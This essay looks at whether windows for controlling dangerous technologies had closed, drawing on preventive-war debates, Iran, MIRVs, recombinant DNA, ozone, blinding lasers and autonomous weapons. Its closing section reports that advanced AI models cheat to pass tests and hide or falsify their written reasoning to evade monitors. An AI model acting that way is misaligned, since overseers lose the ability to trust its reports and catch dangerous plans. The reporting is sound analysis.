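(p − r) × L > W

Suppose that a war now would do 10 units of harm, and that a later war would do 40 and is 50% likely without an attack now. If attacking now would remove the danger for good, it would prevent an expected 0.5 × 40 = 20 units of harm, more than the 10 it would cause. If the enemy would recover and the chance of a later war would still be 30%, attacking would prevent only 0.2 × 40 = 8 units, less than it would cause. Advocates of preventive war tend to assume that a later war is almost certain without an attack and that the chance of one after an attack is close to zero.

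*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the US Defense Department's files, lists the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who argued along these lines while only the United States had the bomb. The idea also influenced American military planners. The historian Gentile says that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans believed strongly in never striking first.

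The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 made the argument for preventive war more urgent. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly favoured starting a war to compel peace, but the administration disowned his remarks. Even so, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988) that worry about the shifting nuclear balance carried great weight at the top of the American government until 1954.

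The United States did have a nuclear lead in June 1950, with nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. Soviet forces could reach America only by flying bombers one way or smuggling a bomb into a harbour. But a committee set up by the US military chiefs had reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could meanwhile have marched into Western Europe. People who spoke of a closing window could point to the lead in weapons, but they had much less evidence that using it would have achieved what they wanted.

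President Truman's advisers considered the question in NSC-68, a strategy paper that a team under the State Department official Paul Nitze wrote between February and April 1950. By then Nitze thought the prospect of war "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter in the book *America's Cold Warrior*. His team expected the Soviet Union to be able to do grave damage to the United States by 1954. They nevertheless rejected preventive war, because they thought it was morally repugnant to Americans and might not succeed, and recommended a very large military build-up. In effect, they proposed to prolong American superiority instead of attacking before it ended.

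The idea of preventive war came back under President Eisenhower. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of a permanent arms race might one day force them to consider whether duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". By the end of 1954 his official policy ruled out preventive war.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* gives moral aversion as probably the most important reason the United States never fought a preventive war. Military doubts in 1949 also weighed against it, so it is hard to know whether the aversion would have been enough if victory had looked easy. The feared Soviet attack did not come in 1954 or later. This doesn't prove that the danger was small, since the two countries came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, but a preventive war would have made war certain.

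### Whether to attack China's programme

Ten years later the American government had the same argument about China, and far more of the records survive. Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to trace the debate from 1960 to China's first nuclear test in October 1964 in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*.

President Kennedy thought the window for stopping China from getting nuclear weapons was closing. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be perhaps "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president considered a nuclear China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act. Kennedy also thought aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear plants.

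The Kennedy administration was alarmed by the prospect of a nuclear China before it had analyzed what one would mean, and nobody in the government prepared a full study during Kennedy's first two years in office. The military chiefs listed their options in April 1963, from propaganda and blockade to using a small nuclear weapon on a Chinese target, but their acting chairman called open military force "unrealistic" unless the Soviet Union approved. In July, Kennedy's envoy to Moscow tried to interest the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in stopping China, but Khrushchev answered that countries become more restrained once they have the bomb.

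In September the son of Taiwan's leader proposed a commando raid on the plants. Kennedy asked whether anyone could really fly 300 to 500 men so far inland without being shot down. That autumn a well-connected columnist assured the public that destroying them was a "technically easy problem". The military chiefs' plan, finished in December, needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same targets.

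Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist in the State Department, then asked two questions that the people who wanted to act quickly had skipped. The first was what China would do with a bomb. In a study he circulated in October 1963, Johnson argued that China would remain cautious, because the United States could destroy it and it could not destroy the United States. He expected China to gain prestige and some influence over its neighbours, but thought the United States could offset this by reassuring its allies.

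The second question was what an attack would achieve. In April 1964 Johnson concluded that it would gain "some time", perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt its plants underground. The United States might not know where all the targets were. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and much of the world would condemn an unprovoked attack. He acknowledged that an attack would have the real benefit of giving India and perhaps Japan less reason to build their own bombs. But he judged that the threat did not justify an attack with these drawbacks. In terms of the formula above, he thought L was smaller than Kennedy feared and r was larger.

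On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided it would be better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open the options of attacking if fighting broke out for other reasons and of acting jointly with the Soviet Union. The president agreed. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador indicated to Bundy that his government was not interested in joint action. Robert Johnson's analysis was probably not the only reason for restraint, since the president was campaigning as the candidate of peace and wanted to avoid a wider war in Asia.

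American intelligence on China's bomb was worse than officials knew. Analysts assumed that the first bomb would use plutonium, and they believed they had found the reactor at Baotou that made it. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a test site that could be ready within two months, but the analysts predicted no test before the end of the year because they thought China could not yet have enough plutonium. On 15 October CIA scientists revised the forecast to a test within six to eight months. China tested a uranium bomb the next day. The uranium plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had thought might never be finished, had been producing material for a bomb since January.

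A president who wanted to strike at the last safe moment would therefore have waited too long. If he had sent the commandos to Baotou, they would have destroyed a plant that was not making plutonium and left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou running.

China announced on the day of the test that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and it did not attack its neighbours in the way Kennedy had feared. Burr and Richelson conclude that the cautious forecasts proved far more accurate than the alarmed ones, and that an attack would undoubtedly have done more harm than good. The second conclusion is very plausible, but it compares history with something that didn't happen. George Rathjens, an official at the US arms control agency, objected in December 1964 that Johnson had given too little weight to the effect on other countries. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan built its own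 weapons in response to India. A delay of four or five years might have changed that sequence or just postponed it.

### Do states act on closing windows?

The American government twice believed that a window was closing and twice let it close. Political scientists disagree about whether this is typical.

Van Evera argues that shifts in relative power cause war in three ways. A declining state may attack because it would rather fight now than later. It may rush its diplomacy and make mistakes. Or it may stop negotiating because it expects the rising state to grow stronger and then break any agreement. He links nine major wars since 1756 to real or imagined windows. He also thinks that large windows are rare and that governments often exaggerate them, so belief in a window causes more wars than real windows do.

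In his 1984 article "Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?", Richard Ned Lebow argued that states mostly do not act on such opportunities. Germany, for example, had a better chance of defeating France in 1905, when war and revolution had weakened Russia, than in 1914, but did not attack.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Van Evera mainly starts with wars and checks whether leaders saw a window closing beforehand, while Lebow starts with closing windows and checks whether war followed. If leaders had seen 20 closing windows since 1756 and fought over nine, a window would be a strong warning of war, but if they had seen 200 and fought over the same nine, it would be a weak one. Nobody has a reliable count, partly because windows that governments ignore leave few records.

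Van Evera tests his theory on Japan in 1940 and 1941, Germany from 1933 to 1945 and the United States from 1950 to 1954. Japan is the clearest example of a state that attacked because it thought time was running out. In 1941 an American embargo was draining Japan's oil reserves, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor while it still had fuel to fight. But leaders in all three cases are known to have worried about time, so the cases are better evidence of how such worry affects a government than of how often it leads to war. Some later work doesn't test the theory. *Putin's Preventive War* explains Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine in this way, but it openly takes the theory as valid and uses it to make sense of uncertain facts.

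Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* uses data on wars since 1648 and finds that rising and dominant powers have rarely fought mainly for security, and much more often for standing among other states. If that is right, some leaders who said they had to act before it was too late were giving a respectable reason for a war they wanted anyway. But motives are hard to code, and fear of losing standing looks much like fear of a closing window.

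Lebow and Van Evera both think that starting a war usually disappoints the state that starts it. New Books Network's *Why Nations Still Fight*, a summary of Lebow's 2026 book on wars since 1945, reports that states that start wars routinely lose, militarily and politically. Van Evera lists surprise attacks from Carthage to Pearl Harbor that gained the attacker little or led to its ruin.

Van Evera's account of July 1914 shows how the fear of acting too late can cut short the time available. Russian leaders believed that whichever side mobilised first would have a large advantage, and they ordered the first measures before Serbia's deadline for answering Austria's ultimatum had passed. A compromise was taking shape when Russia ordered full mobilisation. Germany declared war on Russia only nine days after Austria issued the ultimatum. Van Evera thinks the diplomats would probably have succeeded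 with a few more days, and that Russia gained little by moving first.

### Fifteen or twenty-five nuclear states

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had them. By 1975 there were six, or seven counting India, which had tested a device but not built an arsenal. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

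Kennedy said he feared 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 "unless we are successful", and governments then did many of the things he was asking for. His warning may therefore have been self-defeating, though its failure to come true doesn't prove that it was.

Defenders of the warning can argue that it and similar ones led to action. After the Chinese test, President Johnson appointed a committee under the former defence official Roswell Gilpatric, which called the spread of nuclear weapons a "grave threat" and urged a treaty. The treaty opened for signature less than four years later. The United States also promised to defend allies that might otherwise have wanted their own bombs, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their attempts.

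The warning did not lead directly to a treaty. Burr and Richelson write that Johnson did not use the Gilpatric Committee's report to launch major initiatives. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, encouraged studies of a "nuclear weapons bank" from which India and others could borrow in a crisis. Johnson actively backed a treaty only after more political pressure.

The forecast may also have been too high. Forecasters could count the countries with enough money and physicists to build a bomb, but they could not easily tell how many wanted one. A bomb is expensive, frightens the neighbours and may make its owner a target, so some countries would have chosen not to build one even without a treaty. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* argues that American fears of proliferation and "tipping points" have been out of proportion to the danger and have encouraged aggressive policies, including threats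 of preventive war. Both explanations probably account for some of the gap between 25 and nine. South Korea and Taiwan started work and stopped under pressure, which is good evidence that action mattered there, but it is much harder to tell whether it mattered for countries that never started.

South Africa had gone further than either. It secretly built six bombs, took them apart around 1990, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. It disarmed because the war in neighbouring Angola was winding down, Cuban troops were leaving, and the white government was preparing to give up power. These reasons had little to do with Kennedy's warning. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up weapons that the Soviet Union had left on their territory.

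Building a nuclear weapon has been close to a point of no return. Of the ten countries that have done it, only South Africa has given up its whole arsenal, so a government that hopes to reverse a neighbour's programme after the first bomb is built has one precedent.

### Iran's point of no return

For more than twenty years, Israeli officials have warned of a last chance to stop Iran. They have meant different things by this, and not all of them used the phrase "point of no return".

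| Date | Who | What would be too late, and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | Meir Dagan, head of the Mossad intelligence service | Stopping Iran from learning to enrich uranium, by the end of 2005 | Iran announced its first enrichment in April 2006 |
| Late 2005 | Aharon Ze'evi-Farkash, head of military intelligence | Diplomacy, after March 2006 | Iran accepted limits on enrichment in 2015 |
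| Late 2011 and early 2012 | Ehud Barak, defence minister | An effective Israeli air strike, once Iran had enough equipment inside a mountain at Fordow | Iran filled the site; the United States bombed it in 2025 |
| September 2012 | Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister | Stopping Iran before it had enough medium-enriched uranium for a bomb, by mid-2013 | Iran stayed below that amount and agreed to dilute or convert its stock |
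| June 2025 | The Israeli military | Preventing a bomb, with Iran said to be nearing the point of no return | Israel attacked on 13 June and the United States on 22 June |

Dagan was nearly right about enrichment. Iran mastered it a few months after his date, and no one has been able to remove that knowledge, but a bomb did not follow. Ze'evi-Farkash was wrong about diplomacy by at least nine years. Barak's claim was only about Israeli airstrikes, and he may have been right that they could not destroy Fordow. The United States, which had much heavier bombs and the aircraft to carry them, was still able to attack it.

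Critics see a series of false alarms. Each date passed without an Iranian bomb, and American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its organised weapons work in 2003. In March 2025 they still judged that Iran was not building a weapon. The critics argue that Israeli officials assumed Iran was racing to build a bomb when its leaders wanted only the option of building one.

The officials' defenders reply that efforts to stop Iran continued between the predicted deadlines. Around 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Assassins killed several of its nuclear scientists. Sanctions cut its oil income, and under a 2015 agreement it gave up most of its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief. If these measures worked, the deadlines would have passed without a bomb even if the warnings were sound.

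The years after 2015 help to separate the two views. While the agreement held, Iran kept only a small stock of low-enriched uranium. The United States withdrew in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer. This is good evidence that outside action had affected how near Iran was to a bomb. But Iran then remained that close for four years and, as far as American intelligence could tell, did not decide to build one. Lack of time can't explain that. Either its leaders did not want a bomb enough, or they feared that trying to build one would provoke an attack.

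In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran despite the American assessment three months earlier. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. Afterwards, international inspectors could not verify the whereabouts of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

A second war after eight months fits Robert Johnson's expectation that bombing a nuclear programme delays it, and that whoever relies on bombing may have to do it again. It doesn't prove that the first attack failed, since both countries had other quarrels with Iran. An article in Military Strategy Magazine, written years before these attacks, argues that advocates of preventive war confuse a strike's military effect with the political effect they want. Bombs can destroy centrifuges, but they may leave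 a government more determined to have a weapon. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret programme, which ended only after it lost a war in 1991 and had to admit inspectors.

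## Other technologies that were said to be beyond control

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case because they are hard to make and governments guard them closely. Officials, scientists and campaigners have also argued about whether it was too late to control several other technologies, and in some cases it was too late.

### Multiple-warhead missiles

By the early 1960s engineers could put several nuclear warheads on one missile. With MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), each warhead can strike a widely separated target. The United States began flight-testing MIRVs in August 1968, and the Defense Department said it needed them to get past Soviet missile defences.

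Critics feared that MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets, would reward whoever struck first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, a country that fires all 1,000 destroys 800 and has none left, while its enemy has 200. If every missile carries ten, the attacker can destroy 800 with only 100 missiles and has 900 left.

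The chance to ban MIRVs depended on acting while they were still being tested, because each side could watch the other's test flights from a distance but could not tell how many warheads were inside a missile in its silo. Once one country had tested its MIRVs enough to trust them, the other would have to assume that it was deploying them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) calls this moment the "point of no return".

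Some people in the press and elsewhere suggested that the moment had already passed. A subcommittee heard 15 witnesses that summer and reported in October that it had found "no firm evidence" of this. American developmental tests were due to continue until June 1970, and the Pentagon's head of research knew of nobody in US intelligence who thought the Soviet tests were complete. The subcommittee concluded that the opportunity was "fast slipping away" and urged the government to seek a freeze. Its approach was sensible because it worked out what a ban required and checked whether those conditions still held.

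Most of the people who could have used those months didn't want to, but Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, proposed that both countries stop where they were. *Diverting the Arms Race* (Kieninger, 2016) reports that Smith's agency forecast that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put up to eight warheads on each of its heaviest missiles, so 400 of them could carry 3,200 warheads aimed at American silos. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Smith warned in mid-1969 that with MIRVs "we will both be worse off" in ten years.

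Wheeler (1969) disagreed in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*. He argued that the United States needed MIRVs to keep up with growing Soviet forces and that a pause would not stop work on some 300 Soviet launchers already under construction. He recalled that the Soviet Union had abandoned a pause in nuclear testing in 1961 and carried out 113 tests within a year. He also came close to claiming that the window had closed, writing that if Soviet observers had already concluded from the American flights that the technology worked, they would receive an offer to stop testing "with great suspicion".

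In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling for a halt to strategic weapons deployment. Kieninger writes that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger then designed a proposal for a MIRV ban that would satisfy Congress but include on-site inspections, which they knew the Soviet Union would refuse. In a memoir passage quoted in Krepon's *Why MIRV?*, Smith recalls that the Americans offered to ban deployment but wanted to keep making and storing the MIRVs they had tested. The Soviet side countered with a ban on production and deployment, which nobody could verify, while allowing the tests it still needed. The United States deployed its first MIRVs that June.

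Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had considered more carefully what "a MIRVed world" would be like before passing up the chance of a ban. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon replies in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that Kissinger and the others knew the consequences perfectly well, and the forecasts from Smith's agency support him. But it remains unclear whether a ban was ever achievable, because Nixon forbade Smith to present the full proposal and nobody learned how the Soviet Union would have answered. William Hyland, a close associate of Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the negotiations but doubted that Nixon could have persuaded both the Pentagon and Moscow to accept a ban.

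After 1970 most experts thought it was too late to control missiles with multiple warheads. Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, called this a myth and proposed banning test flights of the land-based ones, which each side could verify from a distance. Armies test missiles even after deploying them, to make sure they still work. The US Air Force had test-launched an average of 43 missiles a year since 1961 and told the Senate that cutting this to between 5 and 10 would reduce its confidence in them. Under a ban, commanders would gradually stop trusting their multiple-warhead missiles and might replace them with single-warhead ones. Governments never tried this, so it is impossible to say whether it would have worked. Even so, Potter had found that the experts' claim was about only one means of control and that another might remain.

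The reversal was incomplete. In 1993 the American and Russian presidents signed START II, a treaty that banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. *Arms control and MIRVs* quotes William Perry, a former US defence secretary, who explains that Russia withdrew after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences, and then built new land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The United States went ahead alone and by 2014 had reduced each of its land-based missiles to one warhead, although its submarines still carry MIRVs. Estimates in 1969 put the cost of installing MIRVs on American missiles at $10 billion to $20 billion. Krepon writes that MIRVs pushed the superpowers' arsenals past 10,000 warheads.

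### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks. One was giving bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics, and the other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated danger. For riskier experiments, these included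 using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the laboratories it funded.

Some critics thought the precautions were far too weak. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff argued in 1976 that people can stop splitting the atom but cannot recall a new form of life. On this view, the safety window would close with the first escape. Others came to think the restrictions were unnecessary, including James Watson, who had signed the letter.

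The evidence increasingly favoured Watson's side. Experimenters exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Laboratories reported no illnesses caused by the new techniques. From 1979 the National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules in stages, and within a few years most experiments needed little or no special approval. In 1982 US regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

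The scientists had given up some months of work and accepted several years of extra paperwork and equipment, a small sacrifice for the chance to learn more before doing something they might not be able to undo. But the case is weak evidence about whether scientists could have controlled a dangerous technology, because the experiments they postponed may never have been dangerous. The restraint also depended on openness. Berg later recalled that everyone observed the pause, but in the same years the Soviet Union was setting up a secret biological weapons programme, and its scientists went on to engineer disease-causing bacteria that resisted antibiotics.

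### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but world production later rose again as other uses grew. Manufacturers said the science was uncertain and that they had no good substitutes for many uses. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely.

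In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station had thinned by about a third each spring. Governments were already negotiating a treaty, but some people in Washington did not want one. In May 1987 newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, preferred to encourage people to wear hats and sunglasses, though he said the newspapers had misrepresented him. President Reagan's economic advisers calculated that the benefits of fewer skin cancers would far exceed the cost of controls, and Reagan backed the treaty.

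Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs before the end of the century. They then tightened the treaty repeatedly. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and paid into a fund that helped poorer countries stop by 2010.

By 1987 it was too late to prevent the ozone hole. CFC-12, one of the most common ozone-destroying gases, stays in the air for about 100 years on average. If all emissions stopped, about 61% of it would still be there 50 years later. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme estimated that if countries keep their current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

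Someone who said in 1987 that it was too late to save the Antarctic ozone layer would have been right about most of the next 80 years, but doing nothing for that reason would have been a terrible mistake. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the Montreal Protocol and its later amendments will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

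### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s, armies could build lasers that would permanently blind a soldier from far away. Sweden and Switzerland proposed restrictions in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross spent several years gathering medical and military evidence. Many governments, including the American one, resisted at first, partly because their forces used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and they didn't want a ban to cover those uses.

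In 1995 a Chinese company offered a blinding laser for sale, and the US Army was about to produce a portable laser that could blind. The Pentagon changed its policy that September, after campaigners publicised its programmes. In October, countries meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The protocol prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, but not lasers that dazzle temporarily or lasers with another purpose that blind someone by accident.

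The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* presents the ban on blinding lasers as the model for acting early, because states agreed on it before the weapons were in wide use. The ban is evidence that governments can prohibit a weapon that already exists and is on sale. But as with the computer repairs before the year 2000, nobody can tell how much harm it prevented. Generals had other ways of disabling soldiers and may not have wanted blinding lasers very much. They gave up little by accepting the ban, and the exemption for other lasers made it even easier to accept.

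### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. In 2013 the countries in the CCW agreed to discuss such weapons, and they have met about them since 2014. The warnings have become more urgent over time:

- In 2023, as UN News (2023) reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.
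- In 2025 Alexander Kmentt, Austria's head of arms control, told reporters that "time is really running out", according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. Robotics and Automation News (2025) quotes Guterres as saying "the window is closing to shape AI".
- In August 2026, ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported, Guterres and the ICRC's president said the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", the targeting of humans by machines.

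These were all warnings that a window was closing but still open. By 2026 it had probably closed in part. The ICRC's paper describes autonomous weapons as already a reality and proposes prohibiting only the worst kinds, which it identifies as unpredictable weapons and those that target people directly. It would let armies use the rest, with limits on where, when and against which targets. ABC News noted in August that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any use on the battlefield. An outside observer often can't tell whether a person or a program chose a drone's target, so it is hard to say what has been lost.

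Supporters of an AI weapons treaty brought ambitious proposals to the November 2026 review conference. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

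According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference's 128 member countries agreed on 21 November only that a group of experts would draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They postponed deciding whether it will be binding until the group has finished. Decisions require consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate for a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

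Governments have missed the 2026 deadline but have not lost every means of control. According to JURIST, campaigners count 98 countries that support a binding instrument or are open to one. Those countries could write a treaty without the others, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997 after the CCW had agreed only to restrict them. But the countries most likely to build the weapons could stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with landmines.

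### Comparing the losses

| Case | Lost for good | Kept or recovered | When people acted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple warheads | The chance to stop them before deployment | Single warheads on American land-based missiles, but not on all Russian ones | The United States finished in 2014, 44 years after first deployment | Billions of dollars and thousands of extra warheads |
| Recombinant DNA | Some research time | Nearly all the benefits of the technology | Before any known harm | Months of delay for some work, then years of stricter rules |
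| Ozone | Decades of ozone, and the health of people harmed by its loss | Probably the ozone layer itself, by about 2066 | 13 years after the first warning | New equipment and chemicals, and billions of dollars in aid |
| Blinding lasers | Little that is known | A ban that countries have largely observed | Before wide use | A few abandoned weapons |
| Autonomous weapons | Probably the chance to act before any existed | Not yet known | Drafting starts 13 years after countries took up the issue | Not yet known |

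In both the first and third rows, a window really did close, but the consequences differed greatly. After governments acted on CFCs, natural processes began to remove the gases from the air. No comparable process removes warheads, so each one stays until a government decides to remove it.

### Technologies that people resisted

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected examples of technologies that people held back from despite strong incentives. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a 2022 essay by the group's founder, Katja Grace, lists human cloning, the genetic modification of people, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), nuclear power and some medical research, among others. For example, from 1979 until the mid-2000s, US rules kept developers from testing most vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills roughly half a million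 people a year.

Grace argued against the belief that people will always build whatever is profitable or gives them power, and her list contains several clear exceptions. The geneticist He Jiankui edited the genes of babies in China in 2018, but a court sent him to prison and few scientists seem to have done the same since.

The list is much weaker evidence about how often restraint succeeds. Some of the incentives may have been smaller than they look, and Grace herself wondered whether countries had given up certain weapons because they weren't useful. Some restraint may be temporary. Rules that hold back a technology can also make people less safe, as the vaccine example suggests. Even if people can stop a technology, they may not be able to make it safe, and stopping it may not be the right choice.

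### Why the cases don't give a base rate

To estimate how often people were right that it was too late to control a technology, researchers would need a record of such claims, written down when they were made, with the outcome of each. No such record exists. Researchers instead look for famous cases, and which cases become famous depends on how they turned out.

Suppose that people have claimed 100 times that a technology was beyond control, and that they were right 50 times. If historians write about 60% of the technologies that were controlled and 15% of those that weren't, a reader will find 30 that were controlled and 7 or 8 that weren't. The claims will seem to have been wrong 80% of the time. The bias can also run the other way, since historians are drawn to disasters and a danger that someone quietly prevented may leave little trace. Without the register, nobody can tell which bias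 is larger. Histories also can't include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write them.

The five cases here were deliberately chosen to include both kinds of result, so the share of false claims among them reflects only how they were chosen. Even a random sample of five would give a very imprecise estimate. If four of five randomly chosen claims that a safety window had closed were false, the true share of false claims could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99% (95% confidence interval).

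In the earlier example, raising the base rate from 20% to 50% nearly doubled the chance that a sense of being too late was correct. Someone who takes a base rate from history should therefore try several values and see whether the decision changes. If it does, evidence about the particular technology is much more useful than another historical comparison.

### Few producers, visible use and substitutes

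The cases can suggest what to look for. Three things seem to have helped people regain control over CFCs. A small number of companies made most of the world's supply, so governments knew whom to regulate. Manufacturers found substitutes. Scientists could measure the gases in the air, so they could detect cheating. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again.

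CFC substitutes were partly a result of regulation. DuPont resumed its search for them in 1986, when controls looked likely again, and the Montreal Protocol gave every producer a guaranteed market for alternatives. An adviser who said in 1985 that CFCs were uncontrollable because nothing could replace them would have been treating a result of weak regulation as a reason not to regulate. Control was still expensive, as Collingridge had warned it would be once a technology was established, but it cost much less than many producers had predicted.

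MIRVs are an exception to this pattern. In 1969 only two countries were close to having them, and each could see the other's tests. There were also substitutes. Critics told the House subcommittee that if Soviet defences grew, the United States could build more submarines or strengthen its silos instead. All three features were present, but control failed because the leaders whose agreement was needed preferred to have the weapon.

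The pause on recombinant DNA experiments held among the scientists it was aimed at, even though many laboratories could do the experiments, outsiders could not easily see them, and nothing else would do the same job. These scientists knew one another and depended on a few funders and journals. They were also giving up the work only for a while, a much smaller sacrifice than a permanent ban would have required.

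These comparisons can't establish which feature matters most. Three features, each present or absent, can combine in eight ways, so five cases leave at least three combinations without an example. But the exceptions suggest that an assessment has to cover more than the technology. It also has to cover whether the people able to build the technology want it and, if they don't, whether that will change.

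Most countries joined the 1997 treaty banning landmines even though mines are cheap, easy to hide and simple to make. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that several European countries have recently withdrawn from it because they feel threatened by Russia. Mines had hardly changed since those countries gave them up, but their governments now saw a greater danger from Russia.

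## Advanced AI and the claim that it is already too late

Advanced AI shares one of the features that helped governments control CFCs. A few companies train the strongest systems, and a few factories make the chips they use. But those companies want to build stronger systems, and governments hope to gain money and military power from them. Since 2025, some of the people most worried about AI have said that it is too late to make AI safe, or have openly asked whether it is.

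### Three versions of the claim

In August 2025 Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told The Atlantic that "we've run out of time" to put adequate technological safeguards in place, because the industry is moving too fast. He compared the companies' existing precautions to seat belts in a car heading for a cliff. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, saw this as a sign that people like Soares were moving "closer and closer to a sort of fatalism".

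Soares had concluded that researchers could not make superintelligence safe in time, but he still thought governments could stop companies from building it. In the same month, he, Yudkowsky and others at MIRI published an introduction to the danger, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would probably end in human extinction, but that "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" could avert it. Soares told Wong that he now spent much more effort on raising awareness than on research. A year later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) were giving away copies of Soares and Yudkowsky's book and asking for "all hands on deck".

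A second version came in April 2026 from a writer who had helped propose the safety policies that several AI companies later adopted. The series *Have we already lost?* asks whether "we, as the AI Safety community" have passed the point after which disaster is both likely and effectively outside "our control". The writer answers no, but first gives five reasons for having become more pessimistic.

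The third version comes from inside the companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two firms. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They described two causes:

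- Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to pass.
- Monitors used to catch dangerous plans by reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

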